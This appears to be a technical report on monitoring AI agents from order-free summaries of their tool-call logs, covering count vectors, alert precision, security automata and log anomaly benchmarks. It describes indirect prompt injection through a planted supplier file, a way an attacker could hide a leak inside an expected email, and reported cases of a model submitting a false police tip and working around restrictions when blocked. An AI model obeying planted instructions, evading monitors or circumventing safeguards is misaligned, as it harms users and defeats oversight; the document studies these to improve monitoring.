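# Monitoring AI agents with order-invariant summaries of their action logs

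## Agent logs, monitors and what a summary without order keeps

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The model reads the task, picks a tool, such as a file search or an email client, and writes its arguments. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model reads the result along with everything before it and picks the next tool, until it treats the task as finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and edit software, work this way, as do agents that handle mail, payments and web browsing.

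Each turn of the loop is a tool call, consisting of the tool's name, the arguments the model supplied and the result that came back. The trajectory is the ordered record of all tool calls in one session. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents it as τ = (s₁, …, s_m), where each step s_t = (a_t, u_t, o_t) holds the tool name, arguments and result. A monitor is a program or model that reads a trajectory, or a summary of it, and scores how suspicious it is.

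*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why people want logs of agents' actions. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have, and somebody has to use the log to work out what happened.

### A session of ten calls

The rest of this report uses a similar, invented session as its example. A user asks an office agent to update a pump's specification sheet and then email the supplier. The agent makes ten calls. The log below omits the text of the results. A token is the unit in which language models read and write text, either a short word or a piece of a longer one.

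| Step | Action | Argument | Seconds | Tokens in call and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | "pump P4 specification" | 4 | 900 |
| 2 | read file | pump specification | 3 | 2,100 |
| 3 | search | "P4 flow tests" | 5 | 800 |
| 4 | read file | flow test results, from the supplier | 3 | 3,400 |
| 5 | edit | pump specification | 9 | 1,500 |
| 6 | read confidential file | highest prices the company will pay | 3 | 2,800 |
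| 7 | search | "P4 supplier contact" | 4 | 700 |
| 8 | read file | contact list | 2 | 600 |
| 9 | edit | pump specification | 8 | 1,300 |
| 10 | send email | to the supplier, 2,400 bytes | 7 | 900 |

This table doesn't show whether the session did harm. The agent opened the price limits at step 6 and emailed the supplier at step 10, so it could have disclosed the limits, but the email may have said only that the new sheet was ready. If the agent had sent the email before step 6, the email could not have included anything the agent read at that step.

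Now reduce the log to the number of times each action occurs. The result is a count vector, or bag of actions. With the actions listed as read file, read confidential file, search, edit and send email, the session gives

c = (3, 1, 3, 2, 1).

Operators often keep resource totals as well. For this session they are 15,000 tokens, 48 seconds of running time and 2,400 bytes sent.

### What order-invariance means

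Let x = (x₁, …, x_m) be a trajectory, and call y a rearrangement of x if y contains the same entries, each the same number of times, in any order. A summary S is order-invariant if S(x) = S(y) whenever y is a rearrangement of x.

Totals meet this condition because addition gives the same answer in any order. Averages, maxima, the set of distinct tools used, and a flag for whether the agent opened a confidential file also meet it. The last action of a session does not, and neither does the number of steps between reading the confidential file and sending the email.

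Two lists of actions have the same count vector exactly when one is a rearrangement of the other. The count vector is therefore the most detailed order-invariant summary, since anyone who has it can compute all the others. A monitor that receives only c must also give the same score to all 50,400 orderings of the ten calls. When a harmful and a harmless trajectory share a count vector, the pair is a count collision, and no adjustment to the monitor will give them different scores.

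The entries in the definition can include durations but not time stamps or step numbers, because sorting by those would recover the order. The table counts the text of each call once, but a model typically processes the earlier history again at every later step, and a provider's bill typically includes that repeated processing. A long file therefore costs more if the agent opens it early than if it opens it last. This means billed tokens can depend a little on the order of work, though hardly enough for anyone to reconstruct it.

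How an operator defines an action can cause a second kind of loss. The vector above has a separate entry for the confidential file. If the operator labeled actions by tool name alone, the session would have four file reads and the vector would be (4, 3, 2, 1), which omits the most interesting fact about the session, that the agent read the confidential file. This is a loss of content, and keeping the steps in order would not recover it.

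A summary can lose order and content independently. A list of tool names in sequence keeps order but drops content, and a monitor that receives only names, counts and sizes is content-blind with or without the sequence. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues test uses weighted word frequencies over the full text of every step, including the results, so it keeps a lot of content but no order.

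*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through agent runs, illustrates the limits of knowing only the order of actions. An investigator with a flat log can see that the agent fetched a web page and later called an email tool, but may not be able to tell whether the email's recipient, subject or body came from that page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

### Why operators keep only totals

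Telemetry is data that running software sends out about its own operation, and many coding agents now export theirs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard. OpenTelemetry's *Signals* distinguishes traces, which follow the path of a request through an application, from metrics, which are measurements captured at runtime. This distinction is close to the one between a trajectory and its totals.

A trace consists of spans, one for each unit of work. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a start time, an end time and, unless it is the first, a pointer to its parent span. Under the conventions for agents, each tool call gets its own span, so a trace of the pump session would hold all ten steps in order.

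A metric is a number that software aggregates before it reaches storage. OpenTelemetry's *Metrics Data Model* describes metrics as time series in which sums combine by addition. It gives volume as the reason for using them, because sending every raw event to storage would take more network and computing capacity than is available for telemetry.

A metric preserves some order because it has one value per interval. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that Claude Code exports metrics every 60 seconds by default, so the 48-second pump session would leave one or two values per metric. The standard also lets operators merge short intervals into longer ones to save money, which removes the order within each merged interval.

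An agent's exported metrics may contain less information than a count vector. Claude Code's metrics cover sessions, lines of code changed, commits, pull requests, tokens, cost, active time and decisions about permission to edit, but not file reads or searches. An operator who wants to count those has to tally log events, which, according to Anthropic, include one for each tool result.

Each distinct combination of labels on a metric is stored as a separate series, so Claude Code never attaches an individual prompt's identifier to a metric, although it does attach one to log events. A session's totals therefore cannot be traced directly to the request behind a particular step.

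Privacy pushes operators in the same direction, but it mostly affects what content they log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists a tool's name as a recommended field, but makes its arguments and results opt-in, with a warning about sensitive information. It also advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, citing storage costs, regulation and the need to control access to user data separately.

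Products follow that advice. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough of telemetry from the VS Code Copilot coding agent, notes that the default export includes metadata such as model names, token counts and durations, but no prompts or tool arguments. The reasons for the advice are decent grounds for not storing what a customer wrote, but weak grounds for discarding the sequence of tool names. For the pump session, that sequence is ten short words and reveals little more about the user than the tool counts do.

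Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* lists a default retention period of 15 days for the production traces of AI agents, with up to 90 days on some plans, compared with 15 months for metrics. Splunk keeps raw traces for 8 days and metrics at one-minute resolution for 13 months. An operator who recorded everything may therefore have only totals left when a complaint arrives in the third week.

Nian and colleagues describe how this affects audits that use machine-checkable rules. One such rule forbids any external network call after access to a certain class of data unless the agent has sanitized the data first. Checking a record against a rule gives one of three verdicts: comply, violate or undecidable. If the record lacks a field that the rule requires, the verdict is undecidable no matter how many events the record contains. For a precedence rule, which requires or forbids one action before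 another, the order of the steps is a required field. An auditor who has only c = (3, 1, 3, 2, 1) cannot decide whether the pump session obeyed a ban on sending email after a confidential read.

### Agents that follow planted instructions

An agent can do harm by mistake or because its user wants it to, but much of the research on monitors deals with hijacked agents, which follow instructions that an attacker planted in text they read. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic description of it.

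*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes prompt injection as involving a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults but that has no authority to direct it. The attack works because the model receives both instructions and data as text. White text on a white web page can hide an instruction from a human reader, but the model can still read it. An agent may process dozens of tool results in one task, and an attacker might control any of them.

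The obvious place for a hijack in the pump session is step 4, where the agent reads a file from the supplier. The file could contain an instruction to look up the company's price limits and include them in the next email. Default telemetry would not store that instruction, because it omits the results of tool calls. But any action the agent took in response would show up in its later calls, which is why Abbasi and colleagues regard the record of tool calls as a natural place to look for a hijack.

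### Monitors and how to score them

A count-based monitor computes its score from the count vector and other totals. A sequence-aware monitor can give a different score when the same actions occur in another order, for example because it checks precedence rules or n-grams (runs of n consecutive actions). An LLM monitor is a prompted or specially trained language model that reads the trajectory and judges it.

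Monitors of every family give each session a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of the harmful sessions and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, p | share of all sessions that are harmful | 100 / 10,000 = 0.01 |
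| Recall, or true-positive rate (TPR) | share of harmful sessions that raise an alert | 90 / 100 = 0.90 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of harmless sessions that raise an alert | 495 / 9,900 = 0.05 |
| Precision | share of alerts that are about harmful sessions | 90 / 585 ≈ 0.15 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | ≈ 0.26 |

So a monitor that catches nine harmful sessions in ten and wrongly flags one harmless session in twenty still sends its operator more than five false alerts for every true one. The harmless sessions are so numerous that a small fraction of them swamps the real cases. In general,

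precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

The first term is the share of all sessions that are harmful and flagged, and (1 − p)·FPR is the share that are harmless and flagged. On a test set where half the sessions are harmful, the same monitor has a precision of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 0.95, and an F1 of 0.92.

This makes published scores hard to apply to a deployment. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share. A reader can use the formula to correct for this if a paper reports both recall and the false-positive rate. The correction assumes that both rates stay the same in deployment, which is optimistic if harmless sessions there look more suspicious than those in the test set.

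AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a monitor's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful session above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC compares one harmful session with one harmless session at a time, it does not depend on prevalence. It is therefore useful for comparing monitors but a poor guide to the workload they create. For example, one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 0.076 at a 2% attack rate.

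An operator can also use the formula to find the false-positive rate a monitor needs. For half of all alerts to be real at a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 0.90, the false-positive rate must fall from 5% to about 0.9%. If only one session in a thousand is harmful, the rate must be about 0.09%, or fewer than one false alert per thousand harmless sessions.

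## Deciding which harms depend on the order of actions

A count-based monitor cannot distinguish sessions with the same totals, however it is tuned, so its builder first needs to know which rules it can check from totals alone.

Suppose a rule R gives every complete trajectory one of two verdicts, comply or violate. A summary S decides R if anyone who has S(x), and knows nothing else about x, can always work out R(x). The test for this is exact:

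S decides R if and only if R(x) = R(y) whenever S(x) = S(y).

To prove this, suppose first that some procedure f recovers verdicts from summaries. If S(x) = S(y), then R(x) = f(S(x)) = f(S(y)) = R(y). Conversely, if all trajectories with the same summary have the same verdict, we can define f to return that verdict.

Trajectories with the same count vector are rearrangements of one another, so counts determine a rule's verdict exactly when rearranging the steps never changes it. If the agent can take its steps in any order, checking swaps of neighboring steps is enough, because a series of such swaps can produce any rearrangement. If even one swap changes the verdict, counts do not determine it.

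The test covers only trajectories that can occur. If a payment tool cannot run without a prior approval, no session will contain a payment before an approval. Counts are then enough to check the approval rule, but only because the tool already enforces it. If a later version of the tool drops this requirement, counts will no longer be enough, even though the monitor has not changed.

### The orderings of the pump session

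Ten distinct calls have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings. The count vector of the pump session, (3, 1, 3, 2, 1), treats the three ordinary file reads as interchangeable, and likewise the three searches and the two edits. The number of orderings that fit it is therefore

10! / (3! · 3! · 2!) = 3,628,800 / 72 = 50,400.

If the rule is that the agent must not send email after reading a confidential file, swapping the confidential read and the email turns every ordering that breaks the rule into one that obeys it, and vice versa. There are therefore exactly 25,200 of each. The chance of a violation is not necessarily one half, because agents do not order their steps at random.

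The count vector discards log₂ 50,400 ≈ 15.6 bits of information about order if all 50,400 orderings are equally likely. This is an upper limit for real sessions, because an agent usually searches for a file before opening it and some orderings hardly ever occur. A session ten times as long with the same mix of actions would lose up to about 205 bits. In either case, the email rule needs only one bit, which records whether an email came after a confidential read.

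### Kinds of harm

In the table below, "counts" includes sums such as the total amount paid.

| Kind of harm | Example of a rule against it | Do counts decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Never call the tool that deletes a database | Yes |
| Quantity | Send at most 20 emails; pay out at most $5,000 | Yes |
| Precedence | Get approval before paying; back up before deleting | In some sessions |
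| Data flow | Never send out information from a confidential file | Only if the session has no confidential read or no outgoing message |
| Rate | Send at most 10 emails in any minute | In some sessions |
| Content alone | Never make a false report to the police | No, and order doesn't help |

A presence rule can catch only the harmful actions that the labels identify. An agent with command-line access can delete a database without calling the deletion tool, and the summary then counts the deletion only as a command. Recording the order of actions would not fix this, because the summary would still omit what the command did.

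Counts are enough to check a limit on a quantity that can only grow, but not on a balance that can also fall. Suppose a company lets an agent have at most $100 outstanding at any time, and the agent makes two $80 purchases and receives one $80 refund. The balance peaks at $80 if the refund comes between the purchases, but at $160 if it comes last, which breaks the rule even though the totals are the same.

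Rate rules depend on timing as well as order. Thirty emails in an hour average one every two minutes, but the agent may have sent all thirty within one minute. Separate counts for each minute come closer to showing whether the agent broke the rule. Eleven emails sent within 60 seconds fall into at most two one-minute intervals, so at least one interval contains six or more. An alert at six emails per interval would catch every such burst, but it would also flag some minutes in which the agent did nothing wrong.

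Data flow is hard to determine, even from a complete log. The order of actions matters because an agent cannot disclose a file before reading it, unless it remembers the contents from an earlier session. But in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a 2000 paper on what software can enforce by watching a program run, Schneider points out that whether information flows from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on what would have happened in other possible runs.

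For example, suppose that in the pump session the confidential file sets a maximum price of $90 and the agent's email offers the supplier $70. If the agent would have offered $70 whatever the maximum, the supplier learns nothing about the file from the offer. If the agent always offers $20 less than the maximum, a supplier who has noticed the habit can work out the maximum. The log would contain the same ten steps, with the same text, in both cases.

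Mechanisms meant to prevent information flow therefore enforce a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run and that, if followed, implies no information has leaked. The ban on email after a confidential read is a rule of this kind. But it also forbids sessions in which the email said only that the new sheet was ready.

For some harms, knowing the order of actions doesn't help a monitor. In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, the model filled out and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as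 spam.

A witness with real information would have opened the same page, filled in the same fields and pressed the same button, in the same order. The harm came from what the text said and the fact that it was false. A presence rule, such as a ban on submitting any form on a live website during tests, could still have caught the session, but it would also have blocked harmless submissions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted as one of four categories of behavior, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

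Order matters more for most of the other behavior in that report, which Anthropic calls "persistence". When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Suppose a session's totals show one refused request and one successful download. The agent may have downloaded what it needed, then been refused something else and stopped. Or it may have been refused first, then worked around the restriction to get the download. Nian and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a policy check blocks an agent's first email, and the agent then rewrites it and gets a person's approval for the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or a way around the block.

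### Three verdicts from the same totals

Counts are enough to check a precedence rule in some sessions but not in others. Suppose the rule is that an approval must come before any payment. A session with no payment complies, and a session with a payment but no approval violates the rule, whatever the order of actions. If a session has both, compliance depends on their order, so counts are not enough to determine whether it complied.

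Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, generalizes this three-way answer. Han studies groups of agents that pass information to each other, and considers every complete run that could have produced the investigator's records. A violation is supported if all of those runs break the rule, ruled out if none does, and unknown otherwise. When the only record is a count vector, these runs are the possible orderings of the session's actions.

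Applying this definition to two rules gives different results:

| What the counts show | "Approval must come before any payment" | "No email after a confidential read" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither action | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Only the approval, or only the confidential read | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Only the payment, or only the email | Supported | Ruled out |
| Both actions | Unknown | Unknown |

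Counts can prove a breach of the approval rule when a required action is missing altogether, but they can never prove a breach of the email rule, because the agent might have sent all its emails before it opened the confidential file.

A more exact rule sometimes makes counts more useful. If each approval covers only one payment, a session with three payments and two approvals violates the rule in any order. With three of each, a monitor can't tell from the counts alone whether the session violates the rule.

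Han also proves that removing records can turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but can never reverse it. With fewer records, more runs fit the evidence, but the real run is still among them. The same argument applies to replacing a log with its counts. If an operator reaches a definite verdict from correct counts, the full log would not change it.

This guarantee fails if the operator treats a missing record as evidence that nothing happened. A total of zero payments rules out a violation only if the count covers every way the agent could pay. Claude Code's standard metrics, for example, omit file reads, so they cannot show that an agent read no files.

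The missing-field test that Nian and colleagues propose is less exact. If the required field is a step's position, the test gives the right answer when a session has both an approval and a payment. When a session has a payment but no approval, the test wrongly treats the record as insufficient, even though the counts are enough. Han's definition is therefore better for judging one session, but the missing-field test is more useful for choosing a log format before any session has run. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of an operator's rules that a given record can decide.

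Checking a rule can narrow an investigation even when the log doesn't show whether the rule was broken. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) treats each fact in a log as true, false or unknown. Its algorithm checks as much of a rule as the log allows and returns the rest as a smaller rule, which can be checked when more information arrives. In one example, a hospital may disclose a patient's health information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient consented beforehand. If the recipient was not the doctor, and the hospital knows only that there was one consent and one disclosure, it still has to find out whether the consent came first.

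The remaining question about the pump session is whether the email was sent before the agent opened the price limits. Time stamps on the company's mail server and file server may show this, even if the agent's operator kept only totals.

Software could not decide whether some rules were broken, even with a perfect log. Garg and colleagues examined the 84 clauses about transmitting information in HIPAA, a US health privacy law. They estimated that software could check every condition in 17 of them and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Other conditions, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious, require human judgment.

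An operator also cannot rely on a task's result to show whether the agents followed the rules. In one of Han's experiments, agents combining reports had to count copies of the same news story only once. In 72 runs, Han broke the mechanism that applied rules of this kind, and the agents still reached the right answer in 43 of them.

### Writing an order rule as an automaton

Schneider represents rules like these as security automata, simple machines that read a trajectory one action at a time. A security automaton has a set of states, at least one starting state, and transitions that give the next state for each action. If the current state has no transition for the next action, the automaton rejects the trajectory. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending a message after reading a file, and needs only two states:

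| Current state | On a file read | On a send | On any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet (start) | Change to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | Reject | Stay |

In the pump session, this automaton changes state at step 2, when the agent opens the old specification sheet, and rejects the email at step 10. It would do so even if the agent had never accessed the price limits, which makes it nearly useless for an office agent. An operator could limit the first column to confidential reads. The automaton would then change state at step 6 and still reject the email at step 10.

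The automaton needs one bit of memory, less than the count vector. But it has to read the steps in order, so it must run either during the session or afterward, before the operator deletes the log.

Automata can also be used to test mechanically whether order matters. With rejection treated as one more state, the test runs every pair of actions in both orders from each state. If both orders always lead to the same state, action counts are enough to determine whether a log breaks the rule. If they ever lead to different states, and the automaton has no redundant states, counts are not enough.

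In Schneider's example, a send and then a read take the automaton from its start state to "file read", while a read and then a send lead to rejection. An automaton that rejects the twenty-first email passes the test, because each email moves it one state forward no matter what happens between emails.

Security automata cover safety properties, which are rules whose violations are complete at a definite step and cannot be repaired afterward. Basin (2012), refining Schneider's work, restates the two requirements for enforcing a rule by monitoring: the sequence of actions must be enough to judge compliance, and a compliant sequence must not have broken the rule at any earlier point. "Back up before deleting" is a safety property, but "answer every request eventually" is not, because an answer could still come while the session is running. Adding a deadline makes it one. Garg and colleagues give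 the example of an organization that must supply a patient's personal records within 30 days of a request.

In formal language theory, a trajectory is a string of symbols, and its count vector is called the Parikh vector. The strings "approve, pay, approve, pay" and "pay, pay, approve, approve" both have the Parikh vector (2, 2). A set of strings is a commutative language if it contains every rearrangement of its members. Counts are therefore enough to decide a rule exactly when the trajectories that comply with it form a commutative language.

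### How much of the order matters

Most of the 50,400 orderings of the pump session differ in ways that don't matter, such as which of two searches came first. A partial order records only the constraints that matter. It is a relation, "must come before", in which no action comes before itself, and if a must come before b and b before c, then a must come before c. Two actions that the relation does not connect can occur in either order. A complete ordering that respects all the constraints is called a linear extension of the partial order.

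*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that sets up cloud servers. The agent first creates a private network. It then creates a virtual switch and a security group, which holds firewall settings, in either order. It can authorize traffic for the security group only after creating the group, and it can start the servers only after creating the switch and authorizing the traffic. The five steps have 120 possible orderings, but only three meet these constraints. A monitor that treated only one of the three as normal would flag sessions in which the agent did everything correctly.

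For the email rule, the pump session's orderings fall into two groups, which the operator can tell apart by comparing the step of the first confidential read with the step of the last email. If the email came later, the agent broke the rule. For the approval rule, the operator compares the steps of the first approval and the first payment.

An operator can write down the constraints from company policy or try to infer them from old logs. Li and colleagues infer them from successful runs in which different language models complete the same task. They can identify two steps as independent only if the logs contain them in both orders. If an agent always makes a backup before editing a file, an operator cannot tell from the logs alone whether this order is required or habitual.

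Li and colleagues' system uses the inferred constraints to run tasks faster. An unnecessary constraint slows the work down a little, while a missing one can make it crash. In a monitor, an unnecessary constraint causes false alerts and a missing one lets harmful sessions through.

Learning safety rules from successful runs is also a problem, because success only shows what the software allows. A payment system may well accept a payment that nobody has approved, and logs of such payments would make it seem that approval and payment can come in either order. The approval rule therefore has to come from the people who set it.

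### Counts as evidence

Even when counts cannot show whether a session broke a rule, they may still indicate how likely a violation is. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful, suppose that 60 of the harmful sessions and 300 of the 9,900 harmless ones contain both a confidential read and an email. Counts cannot show whether any of these 360 sessions broke the email rule. But one in six of them is harmful, compared with one in a hundred overall, so they are a good place for an investigator to start.

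Larger totals can raise the odds further. Suppose a session has r confidential reads and s emails. If the agent took these steps in random order, the chance that all the emails came first, and so that the agent obeyed the rule, would be

r! · s! / (r + s)!.

If the order is random, the chance of obeying the rule is 1/2 with one read and one email, 1/10 with two reads and three emails, and 1/20 with three of each. Real agents don't act in random order, and one that always sends its emails before reading any files would obey the rule no matter how many there were of each. But an operator who sees many of both actions has more reason to check the order.

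Harmful sessions may also have unusual totals for reasons unrelated to order. An instruction planted in a supplier's file can make the agent do extra work, such as another search, file read and email. An attacker can avoid this trace by having the agent change an email the user had already asked for. In the pump session, the email to the supplier was part of the task, so adding the price limits to it would not change the number of emails.

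The most accurate score a monitor can give a count vector is the share of sessions with that vector that are harmful. If 5 of every 100 sessions with the vector (3, 1, 3, 2, 1) are harmful, all 100 get a score of 0.05, including the 5 harmful ones. An operator has to use real logs to measure how often harmful and harmless sessions have the same vector.

### Why more information does not always make a better monitor

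The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, puts a general limit on summaries. Let X be the full trajectory of a session and let Y record whether the session is harmful. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For any summary S,

I(Y; S(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

The two sides are equal when the discarded details do not change the probability of harm, that is, when P(Y | S(X)) = P(Y | X).

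In an extreme case, every session has the same counts as the pump session, and the harmful sessions are exactly the half in which the email comes after the confidential read. The full trajectory then provides one bit of information about harm, while the counts provide none. The best monitor of full trajectories has an AUROC of 1, and every count-based monitor has an AUROC of 0.5.

At any given false-positive rate, the best monitor of full trajectories achieves at least as much recall as the best count-based monitor, because anyone with the full trajectory can compute the counts and run the count-based monitor on them.

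"Best" here means the best monitor possible with unlimited data. With little data, a count-based monitor may perform better. Five kinds of action can form 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different sequences of ten calls, but only 1,001 count vectors. A builder with 500 labeled sessions will seldom see the same sequence twice, and a monitor trained on sequences can easily overfit to chance patterns in those sessions. Restricting the monitor to short runs of actions, or to a few precedence rules, reduces this risk, but only by ignoring most of the order.

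An LLM monitor can draw on the language model's earlier training, so it may need few or no labeled sessions, but it can still misinterpret the extra information. In Han's experiments, a language model without worked examples identified 26% of broken mechanisms from the agents' public outputs and 63% from internal records. With a generic prompt, its verdicts were often more certain than the records supported. Stating in the prompt what evidence each verdict required largely fixed this.

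Han also removed irrelevant records to see whether the model would keep its conclusion, as an ideal reader would. With one fixed prompt, the model kept its conclusion in all 287 valid pairs of cases from Han's own benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 pairs from a workflow that other developers had built.

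## Testing whether counts are enough for a given set of logs

A builder with a written rule can prove whether counts are enough to apply it, but many builders have only past sessions that people have labeled harmful or harmless. Four checks can help show what a monitor of those sessions would lose by ignoring the order of the steps.

| Check | Sign that counts are enough | Sign that they are not |
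|---|---|---|
| Look for count vectors that harmful and harmless sessions share | Few harmful sessions share one, even though most vectors recur | Many do, and their full sequences differ |
| Train the same detector with and without order | Both versions score about the same | The version with order scores clearly higher |
| Shuffle the actions within each session and score again | A detector retrained on shuffled sessions does as well | It does worse |
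| Build pairs of sessions with equal counts and opposite verdicts | Nobody can build a realistic pair | Somebody can |

Much of the published evidence comes from system logs, the records that servers and other machines keep of their own operation. Detectors for these logs look for anomalies, most of which are failures. Each event in a system log corresponds to an action in an agent's log.

### Looking for count collisions

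To find collisions, group the labeled sessions by count vector. Suppose h_v harmful and n_v harmless sessions have the vector v. A count-based monitor must flag all of them or none, so it makes at least min(h_v, n_v) mistakes on them. Its mistakes on the whole data set therefore number at least

Σ_v min(h_v, n_v).

The next step is to group the sessions by full sequence and calculate the sum again. The difference between the two sums is how much knowing the order could lower this minimum.

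*A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2024) examines six widely used log data sets. One comes from HDFS, the Hadoop Distributed File System, which stores large files in blocks across many machines. Each sequence in this data set contains the events for one block. Of the 575,061 sequences, 16,838 are anomalous.

| Sequences grouped by | Distinct groups | Anomalous sequences that share a group with a normal one |
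|---|---|---|
| Full sequence of events | 26,814 | 17 (0.1%) |
| Count vector | 666 | 316 (1.9%) |

The number of groups falls so far because much of the variation in order is incidental. The three most common normal sequences, which cover 151,635 blocks, contain the same 22 events. They differ only in whether one event comes after the first, second or third occurrence of another.

The 316 anomalous sequences have nine distinct count vectors, which 230 normal sequences also have. A monitor that flagged those nine vectors, along with every vector found only in anomalous sequences, would catch all the anomalies and raise 230 false alerts, for an F1 of 0.993. The same approach with full sequences would raise 14 false alerts, for an F1 above 0.999. Even a detector that had all the labels in advance, which no real detector does, would gain very little from order on this log.

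Order can't separate the 17 anomalies that share a full sequence with a normal block. Either some labels are wrong or the blocks differ in something the event names omit, such as timing. That leaves 299 anomalies, or 1.8% of the total, that order could help to separate.

Most of the others are easy to tell apart by their counts. For example, 2,950 of the anomalous blocks have only two events. Another 3,182 have the same events as the most common normal count vector, plus one extra.

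Landauer and colleagues also ran simple detectors on HDFS. They trained the detectors on about 1% of the normal sequences and used them to score all the other sequences. The count-vector detector compares a new sequence with each training sequence by adding up the differences between their counts, and flags the new sequence if no training sequence is close enough.

| Detector | Recall | False alerts | F1 |
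|---|---|---|---|
| Count vectors | 0.990 | 1,373 | 0.956 |
| 2-grams with sequence length | 0.902 | 1,358 | 0.910 |
| 3-grams | 0.933 | 3,273 | 0.877 |
| 2-grams | 0.804 | 1,311 | 0.854 |
| Sequence length alone | 0.370 | 56 | 0.539 |
| 10-grams | 1.000 | 552,640 | 0.057 |

The 10-gram detector flagged every sequence, most likely because of a fault in its scoring or threshold. If so, its F1 doesn't show whether order is useful. The most common normal sequence makes up 13% of the normal ones, so a random training sample of about 5,600 would contain it hundreds of times, and the detector should have recognized every run in it. The results also give a threshold for the 2-gram and 3-gram detectors but none for this one. Long n-grams often cause false alerts, because the log's 33 event types can form about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ runs of ten and a small training sample contains few of them, but that doesn't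 explain why the detector flagged the most common sequence.

The same group's code for *count vector clustering* gives a smaller gap on another version of HDFS, with an F1 of 0.989 for counts and 0.951 for n-grams. But neither comparison isolates the effect of order. Adding sequence length, an order-invariant total, raised the 2-gram detector's F1 from 0.854 to 0.910, so that detector seems to have lacked information about quantity. Counts may have scored higher because they measure quantity better, so these results don't show that order is useless.

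The collision check also needs sessions with the same counts, and agent logs may have few of them. HDFS has an average of 863 sequences per count vector, so if harmful and harmless sequences often had the same counts, the check would detect this. Agents' sessions are longer and more varied. A session of 100 calls to 20 tools can have any of about 5 × 10²¹ count vectors, so in a set of a few thousand sessions nearly every vector may be unique. The check would then find no collisions, whether or not order mattered.

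A builder should report how many sessions share a count vector with another session. If few do, it helps to look for near-collisions by finding, for each harmful session, the harmless session with the closest counts. Merging similar tools into one action also produces more collisions, but some of those will occur because merging discards information. The builder still has to test the monitor on sessions it was not trained on, since it could score perfectly on the training sessions by memorizing unique vectors.

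### Running the same detector with and without order

A cleaner test of order keeps the detector the same and removes only its access to order. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, makes this easy. It processes a sequence by attention, in which each entry i collects information from the others:

z_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.

The vector v_j represents the content of entry j, and the weight a_ij depends on the contents of entries i and j. Since the order of addition doesn't change a sum, rearranging the entries only rearranges the outputs z_i, and their average stays the same. Transformers normally get information about order from position encodings, which are numbers added to each entry to mark its place. Without them, a transformer that averages its outputs is order-invariant.

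This doesn't hold for most language models, because each entry can attend only to earlier ones. Such a model can pick up the order even without position encodings, so removing the encodings would not be a valid control.

Wu, Li and Khomh (2025), in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, compared transformers with and without position encodings. On the public logs they studied, including HDFS and BGL, the order of events made no significant difference to anomaly detection.

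The HDFS result fits the collision counts, which showed that order could add almost nothing. Order matters so little in BGL, the log of a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, because of how the log was labeled. Engineers labeled each of its 4.7 million messages separately (Le and Zhang, 2022, *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*). Researchers then usually cut the log into windows and treat a window as anomalous if it contains at least one anomalous message. This rule depends only on whether such a message is present, so counts are enough to apply it. Landauer and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.993 on individual BGL messages just by flagging every message whose type did not occur in a sample of normal messages.

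Comparing two different detectors cannot replace this test. Suppose a transformer that reads full messages in order beats a simple detector that receives only count vectors. The transformer may have gained from the wording of the messages rather than from their order. Windows of varying length may also hurt the simple detector, because a window twice as long has roughly twice as many of every common message. Showing that order made the difference would require a control that gave the simple detector the order and changed nothing else.

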